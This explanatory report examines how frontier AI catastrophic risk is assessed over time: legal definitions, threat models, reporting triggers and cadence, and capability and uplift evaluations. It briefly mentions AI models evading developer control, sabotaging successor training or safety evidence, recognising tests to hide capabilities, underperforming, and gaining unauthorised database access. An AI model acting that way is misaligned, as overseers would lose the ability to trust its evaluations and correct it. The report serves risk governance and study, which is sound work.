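# Ongoing assessment of catastrophic risk from frontier AI: methods, limits and who should do it

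## What ongoing assessment of catastrophic AI risk means

Ongoing assessment of catastrophic AI risk means repeatedly examining frontier AI models to judge whether they could contribute to mass death or the destabilisation of society. This happens on a schedule and after significant changes, instead of once before release. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model that drafts letters may also be able to find a flaw in a bank's software or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure.

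No AI model has yet contributed to a catastrophe on that scale, so assessors have to estimate the chance without past cases to go on. But models have already shown some of the abilities that could contribute to one. They have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

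### Where catastrophe begins

No agreed line separates serious harms from catastrophic ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing its gravest risks, uses the term "in its plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no general threshold for the number of deaths. Anthropic explains in a footnote that, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

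California's legislature chose numbers. In September 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including its storage and use, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of the following in it:

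- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than this type of AI model. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

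California's threshold is far lower than Anthropic's, but its definition is also narrower in some ways. A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's expert help would meet the statutory definition without coming anywhere near destabilising global systems. A shift of power over many years towards whoever controls the best AI, with no single incident, could be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense but would not meet California's definition. The statute's cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so a billion-dollar attack would seem to fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directed every step and left only the skilled work to a model.

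Anthropic does not try to reconcile the two lines and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A reader who sees a company rate its catastrophic risk as "low" therefore has to check what the company counts as a catastrophe. This also matters outside California because, according to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### The main threat models

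A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophic harm. Four threat models come up often.

The fear with biological and chemical weapons is that a model will supply the expertise that would-be attackers lack, whether they are novices copying a known weapon or a well-funded team designing a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

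The fear about cyberattacks is that models will find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Bengio and colleagues collected evidence that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

Loss of control covers cases where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic focuses on sabotage inside important organisations, especially AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

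Automated AI research means AI models doing the work of the teams that build them. The harm is indirect because a sharp speedup in AI progress could make every other threat arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation.

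Assessors differ in which threats they include. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the three threat models in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report has no separate threat model for cyberattack, which California's legislature names explicitly. The choice of threats matters because an overall rating of "low" applies only to those the assessor included.

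### Capability, hazard and risk

A capability is something a model can do, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of hazard and risk from established safety standards.

In a bay with sharks, a shark's ability to kill a swimmer is a capability, and the presence of sharks where people swim is a hazard. The risk depends on how often sharks and swimmers meet and how those meetings end, so it can't be estimated from the sharks' capability alone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the bay would see two attacks a decade without protection, and that nets and lookouts cut this to one. That one attack a decade is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. It is also an absolute figure, because it states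 the total risk rather than a difference from a baseline. If a tour operator then starts throwing bait to the sharks and this adds a tenth of an attack per decade, that increase is the operator's marginal risk.

Nine more operators then do the same. Each compares the bay with how it was the day before and reports an extra tenth of an attack, which sounds tolerable. But the ten operators together have doubled the number of attacks. Percentages make the later boats look even better, because the first raised the risk by 10% and the tenth by only about 5%, although both added the same amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

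US aviation has a limit on risk itself: a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier AI companies instead mostly measure what their models can do. They usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold captures the possibility of harm but tends to neglect the circumstances, such as who is trying to cause harm and what else stands in their way.

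The real disagreement is over marginal risk, which in the debate about competition between companies means the risk that one developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list other baselines in use, including human performance, the world in 2023 and the company's own previous model. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

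There is a decent case for comparing a model's risk with that of other models. Nobody has good data on the absolute probability of an unprecedented disaster, but comparing two models is at least feasible. If an equally capable model is already available with weaker safeguards, one company's stricter safeguards may protect very few people. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

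The objection is that small increases in risk can add up, as with the ten tour boats. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, because the increases pass unnoticed as they accumulate. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. The choice of baseline can hide the problem altogether. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes developers as inconsistent in specifying whether they compare a new model with a world that lacks modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A marginal figure is close to useless without its baseline, and one measured against a competitor's latest model cannot show whether the total risk is rising. Anthropic says it reports the residual risk for each threat and acknowledges when that risk is significant,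 even where the company adds little to it. This practice answers much of the objection if companies follow it.

### Why one check before release is not enough

Developers often use a model internally well before making it public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Staff could use it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Internal models can have access to training infrastructure and security controls that customers' models do not, and staff sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters.

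Some models are never released. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic made heavy internal use of a model it had no plans to release. In mid-July 2026 this was the company's most capable model overall, though only slightly. A rule requiring testing before release would never have applied to it. Outside evaluators can also miss part of the risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, but the risk also depends on how developers use and govern the models internally.

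A model can become more capable in use after release, even if the model itself doesn't change. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and identify three sources. Users can give a model more computing power while it works on an answer. They can build better systems around it, with software tools, refined prompts or several copies of the model working together. They can also combine it with something the original testers never had, such as classified data. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Such gains cost little compared with training a new model, and once someone publishes a method, anyone can copy it.

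Not every new tool needs a new assessment. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capabilities. But developers cannot predict which ones will, so a test result from launch day becomes less reliable over time, at a rate nobody knows in advance.

Safeguards also change, and sometimes they are not running. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this screening that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Even if the classifiers had passed every test before release, they could not have screened conversations that never reached them. Attackers adapt too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted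 between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to biological misuse, and traces how malicious use had changed since its three reports of 2025.

Finally, other developers' models change what people can already do. Goemans and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models and try to remove their safeguards. As freely available models catch up, the marginal risk of an older commercial model falls, even though that model is no safer and the total risk may well have risen.

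Repeating a flawed test does not fix it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Later rounds of assessment therefore need new kinds of evidence, especially about how people use the models.

### The assessment cycle

Ongoing assessment is a repeating cycle. A scheduled date, a more capable model or a change in how people use an existing one may trigger a new round. Assessors then test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and use the results to estimate the residual risk for each threat model. Someone other than the author checks the estimate, and someone with authority decides whether to release the model, restrict it, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. Once the model is in use, inside or outside the company, people watch for misuse, failures and near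 misses, and what they learn can trigger another round.

Anthropic's reports from 2026 illustrate most of the loop. In February the company argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument with the help of non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low. Anthropic had also rated misalignment risk "very low" in February, but raised the rating to "low" in August after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty, and kept the new rating when it released its next model, Claude Fable 5.1.

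Three kinds of organisation do this work. Developers test their own models, write the risk reports and usually decide what happens next. Independent evaluators, such as METR, are separate from both the developer and the government, and they test models or review a developer's claims about risk. Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test advanced models.

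## How often to assess, and which events call for a new assessment

A developer may start a new assessment because a scheduled date has arrived, a model has changed or something has gone wrong. Most of the rules now in force combine these triggers, which is necessary because each has a gap when used alone. Events at Anthropic in 2026 exposed most of these gaps.

### Dates, models and events

If reports are due on fixed dates, a company has to write them even if everyone there believes that nothing has changed. But a report can become outdated before the next one is due. Anthropic's first company-wide risk report, of February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and staff began using the much stronger Mythos Preview on 24 February. On 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, METR (2026) published its outside review of the report's section on automated research,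 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR noted in a footnote that neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview.

A release is the easiest model-based trigger to recognise, and it comes when the company can still hold the model back. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. But a release trigger misses any model the company keeps to itself, and this gap is growing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive still regards a pause in development itself as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part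 2*). Models may therefore keep improving inside the company during the pause, with no release to trigger a test.

Triggers based on a jump in capability or a new internal use can cover such models. But someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to measure the jump and decide whether it is big enough to count.

Event triggers are the best grounded of all because they respond to things that have happened, but they work only if somebody notices the event. Nobody noticed the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, in time for it to trigger an early assessment. According to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the internal setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so normal monitoring did not pick up the problem. The fixed date did not help either, since the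 February report came out in the tenth month of the lapse.

Events at a competitor can also prompt a new assessment. Anthropic went back through 141,006 past test runs and found three security incidents that it had missed at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, attributes this search to events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asks which period and which models the search covered, and whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no other incidents. These are fair questions to ask about any system that relies on event triggers, because a company with no recorded incidents may be safe or may not have looked for them.

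### Anthropic's timetable

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. It combines a schedule for assessments with two model-based triggers.

Anthropic's schedule requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a coverage date, which may be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this lag in July so that authors would not have to work in last-minute changes. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July and was published on 14 August, the full 30 days later. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

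Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

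Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is an example of an analysis made between reports. It covers only Mythos Preview, and Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the date of the update, 7 April, staff had been using the model for six weeks. An earlier version of the policy applied at the time, but the current one would not necessarily have produced a faster answer. Its 30-day deadline for publishing runs from the company's determination, not from the first day of use, so a slow determination also delays the deadline.

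The policy has no equivalent trigger for incidents. If a safeguard fails the day after a report comes out, Anthropic has to discuss the failure in its next report, which may be six months away. (Incident-reporting laws fill part of this gap.)

The model-based triggers also depend on definitions that Anthropic can change. It has revised its threshold for automated research twice since February, most recently a week before the August report's coverage date. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady trend might well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. thezvi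 expects any leading company to adjust a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a decision is pending.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed to investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold after all (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This was perhaps the most important change in the company's risk picture since August. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical document that accompanies the model), dated the previous day, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, the policy's triggers between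 reports apply to individual models, and the determination in the prospectus did not rest on any individual model.

### The EU Code and the US state laws

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, as published in July 2025, requires a full risk assessment before a company places one of the most advanced models on the European market. The company also runs lighter tests during development and afterwards, at trigger points it sets in advance, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access.

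A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing power for running the model, a serious incident and advances in testing methods. These cover most of the gains Goemans and colleagues describe that come from outside the model itself. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must in any case send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where a more capable model will reach the market within a month.

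On paper, this is the most complete of the three sets of triggers, and the only one in which a failure can force a new assessment of the model. It is weaker on internal use, because the reports concern models on the European market and seem largely to exclude a model used only within the company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must also review their overall safety framework every year.

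The duty to send summaries covers only the assessments the developer has made, so if those are thin, the summaries will be too. The three-month interval is also just a default. State officials may learn about an unreleased model months before anyone else, but because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, nobody outside the government can check whether they are any good.

| Rules | By date | When a model changes | When something goes wrong | Models kept in-house |
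|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Report every 3 to 6 months | Separate analysis of much more capable public models and much riskier internal ones | Discussion in the next report | Included if Anthropic judges them much riskier than earlier models |
| EU Code | Update every 6 months for the most capable models on the market, with exceptions | Full assessment before market release; update after material changes | Update if the safety case no longer holds | Largely outside |
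| SB 53 | Internal-use summary every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | Transparency report at release | Separate incident report | Included, but confidential |

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Similar laws can set different deadlines, so a developer can't assume that a summary written for California will satisfy the other two states.

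### Assessing the company instead of the product

Release-based testing examines the harm that a product's customers could do or suffer, while a company-wide assessment covers everything the company is running on a given date, whether or not it is for sale.

In mid-2026, Anthropic was making heavy internal use of Model 2, which it had not released. According to Axios, staff used it for coding, for generating data and as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. A hidden flaw in such a model could spread into the code and training data of its successors even if no customer ever used it. The public learned of Model 2 from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, because the policy covers certain internal models.

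METR applied the same idea in a pilot exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The assessment covered a fixed period, so it didn't depend on whether any of the companies released anything.

A company-wide report still does not cover every model. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release, and nobody could write a full analysis of each one. Its policy therefore requires a report to cover an internal model only if the company has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. A model that carries out fully autonomous research on a large scale always meets this test. The test does not cover chemical and biological risk, so an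 unreleased model that was no better at research but unusually good at weapons biology would not have to be included, even though an employee could misuse it or an outsider could steal it.

An assessment can also last longer if it states the conditions under which its argument would cover a later model. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) built its argument around Claude Opus 4, the model it had studied most closely, and set out such conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 met them. Stated conditions also help readers tell when a report has expired, which they can't judge from its publication date alone.

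### How a report ages

Suppose someone consults a risk report the day before the next one is due. The report is six months old, and the facts in it may be 30 days older. How much has the field changed in that time?

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of how far a report falls behind the frontier. The index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With a six-month cycle and a 30-day lag, a report can be up to seven months out of date, which puts it about 8 points behind the current frontier (14 × 7/12). A three-month cycle would reduce the maximum gap to about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12). The gap falls by less than half because the 30-day lag stays the same.

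Progress also comes in jumps. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best of 169. That one release added about as much as four months of progress at the trend rate.

A safety margin can run out between six-monthly reports. If an assessor found that the best current model was 6 points short of the level at which it would need stronger safeguards, new models would, on trend, use up that margin in about five months, before the next report was due. (Both the margin and the ability to locate that level on the index are hypothetical.) A jump like Fable 5.2's would use up five of the six points in one day. For the finding to hold until the next report, the margin on the coverage date would have to be at least 8 points, or about 13 to leave room for one such jump on top of the trend.

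Anthropic's original policy set an explicit margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). In October 2024 the company dropped the number because it believed the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about the precise buffer. That was probably right, but reports still need a margin, and nobody now states how large it is.

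Outside review adds further delay. METR's first review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. Its second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), followed on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. If the trend held, the frontier had risen by more than 4 points by then. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This is a valuable check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it was nearly four months late as an early warning. The system card for Mythos 5.2 came out four days later.

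The 8 points do not measure a change in risk, because the index measures general ability and a catastrophe may depend on one particular skill. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. But on an internal test of 449 real research problems from Anthropic, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The company estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, according to 吕's article. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, as Mythos 5 is above Mythos Preview on the index but below it on the research problems, where Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

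The index is useful for estimating how out of date a report is, but not how much risk has risen since the report was written. Residual risk depends partly on things that no benchmark measures. For example, contractors' conversations went without bioweapon filters for eleven months, and this did not change any model's score. Risk also need not rise evenly with ability. A gain of ten points on the index might make little difference, and one more point might then let a novice complete the step at which all earlier attempts had failed.

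### The cost of assessing more often

Reports age quickly, but Anthropic's early experience is the best evidence against writing one every month. Its first policy required comprehensive testing every three months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late, and that the teams used the delay to improve their elicitation, meaning how they draw out a model's full capabilities. This improved the results, but some evaluations still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly or improving their methods.

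A company has an interest in testing less often, so this account deserves some suspicion. But the mechanism is plausible, because a rushed test tends to understate what a model can do. A reassuring result from weak elicitation is worse than an older result from careful elicitation.

Frequent assessments are also of little use if the tests no longer measure differences between models. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had reached their ceiling and no longer registered improvements. Running them monthly would produce the same top scores each time and take up staff time that could go into building harder tests.

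Reviewers need time as well. The August report is 186 pages long, and METR published its review of the section on automated research 83 days after the report came out. On a three-month cycle, the review would have appeared about a week before the next report, too late to influence it. If a company must complete a full assessment before each release, every extra test delays the launch, which gives the company a commercial reason to choose quicker tests over better ones.

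These arguments weigh against frequent full assessments but are much weaker against small, frequent checks. The EU Code already separates the two, with light tests at trigger points and a full assessment at longer intervals. Some of the most useful checks would require no model testing. For example, someone could confirm every week that the filters and logs are running on each route into the company's models, including the routes that only contractors use. That would take little staff time, and it could have caught within days a lapse that lasted eleven months. Given what is known about rushed testing, a full report every three to six months seems defensible if checks like this continue in between and a serious failure can bring the next report forward. Anthropic's policy does not yet provide for early reports after a serious failure.

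Amodei wants the law to go further and require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. An embedded evaluator can start assessing a new model when staff start using it, without waiting for a coverage date or for the company to determine that the model matters. The public would still depend on dated reports, because people outside the company can't see what the evaluator sees until someone reports it.

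## Testing what models can do and how they tend to behave

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, on the assumption that some user will eventually get that much out of it. A behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks the rules of a task to finish it. Assessors need both because a model with dangerous capabilities may still behave well, and harmful tendencies may not matter if the model is too weak to do much damage.

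### A capability evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts with a threat model. In one such model, someone with a science degree but no laboratory training wants to reproduce a known virus and has a chatbot to help.

The assessor then looks for the skill that limits this attacker. Many biosecurity researchers point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that lets a trained virologist work out why an experiment failed. Book knowledge is probably not the limit, since textbooks and papers already supply much of it. If the assessor picks the wrong skill, even a very precise test of it will reveal little about the threat.

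In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search.

Then the assessor has to elicit the model's best performance. This usually calls for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a model whose safeguards make it refuse a task may still be able to do it. The model also needs time to reason, suitable tools and often more than one attempt.

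A model's test score means little without a human baseline. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a set of virology questions, which looks low, but it beat 94% of the expert virologists. The experts, who had internet access, averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their own specialities.

Finally, the assessor compares the result with a threshold. Under Anthropic's definition at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. A quiz score can't establish whether a model can do this. A very low score would be reassuring, because a model that can't diagnose a failed experiment could hardly guide a novice through one, but a high score would leave the question open. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not shown that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer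 rule this out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps people, rather than what the model can do alone. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do.

Anthropic described one such trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, people who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people who had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times the internet-only average. The groups were small, with error margins of 11 to 13 points on each average, so the multiple is only a rough estimate. The trial also tested only planning, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working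 weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in February 2026, describes a preregistered trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. One arm could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both arms attempted five tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the model arm, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only arm, and the difference was not statistically significant.

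Those percentages come to about four people in one arm and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main outcome. The individual tasks are more informative. The model arm did better on four of the five, and its success rate on growing cells was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% in the other arm, a difference just short of conventional significance. When the team pooled the data, it estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence best fits a modest benefit, but it is also consistent with no benefit or with models more than doubling the likelihood of success.

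A computer-based trial from the same month found far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

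The two trials' results are compatible. The models of 2025 seem to have supplied much of the knowledge people lacked, but the physical work remained difficult. This also shows how much a quiz like the virology test can overstate a model's practical help.

The laboratory result is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are more than a year newer. In Anthropic's trial, two models that the company released on the same day produced average scores 21 points apart, and a year of progress can easily make a larger difference. Small improvements also multiply across the steps of a long procedure. If a procedure has five independent steps and a novice has a 55% chance of completing each, the novice completes the whole procedure about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If a better model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the success rate more than triples, to about 17%. Almost nobody would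 have succeeded in a trial of the older model, and that result would not have predicted the increase.

A positive result lasts longer than a null one, since newer models are seldom less capable than old ones, although better safeguards can keep the help from reaching users. Laboratory trials are slow to run and publish, so a null result is usually about superseded models by the time anyone reads it. (Even a solid uplift figure needs further assumptions, such as how many people would try, before it can enter a risk calculation.)

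### Weak elicitation and later gains

A model that fails a test without deliberately underperforming has still failed only under one particular set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. The novices left some of the models' ability unused, so more skilled users would probably have gained more.

A model's performance can depend as much on computing power as on the operator's skill. In March 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company. When the team raised each model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), performance rose by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. The operator needed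 a larger budget but no extra expertise. An assessor who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported much weaker performance.

Tools have a similar effect, as with Google DeepMind's Big Sleep. Assessors can't test with tools that nobody has built yet, but they can report the tools, attempts, tokens and staff time behind each result, which lets readers judge how easily someone else could do better. METR (2026) reported some of this for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR used five tasks and had ten business days of access, whereas customers have months to experiment after release.

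### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can then no longer measure how much better one of these models is than another, or how far any of them is from a dangerous level of capability. METR's work on software tasks is a well-documented example of saturation.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which METR finds by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model is reliable only on tasks shorter than its time horizon. With b = 1, chosen here for simplicity, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at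 least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

The fit depends on having tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A larger set was introduced in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models already failed relatively few of those tasks too.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recounts predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap that would take over a year of progress to cover even if horizons doubled every four months.

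The interval was so wide partly because the result depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of these tasks were hacking contests and machine-learning problems, which developers train on anyway. Even if no company cheats, a model can therefore improve faster on the kinds of task in the test than on other work.

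The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks where METR had to estimate the time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable a model is now. This limits their use in risk assessment, because capability thresholds concern a model's present level.

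By June, METR could not set any upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend, some information from Anthropic and a few of the model's weaknesses, such as poor choices of what to measure in an open-ended research task. This judgement is reasonable, but the 38 tasks alone could not have established it.

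### METR's capability update of November 2026

To address this problem, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) on 20 November. The paper evaluates publicly available models on skills that could speed up AI research and concludes that these skills are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for task length on the original plot, although METR gives seven months for its original work.

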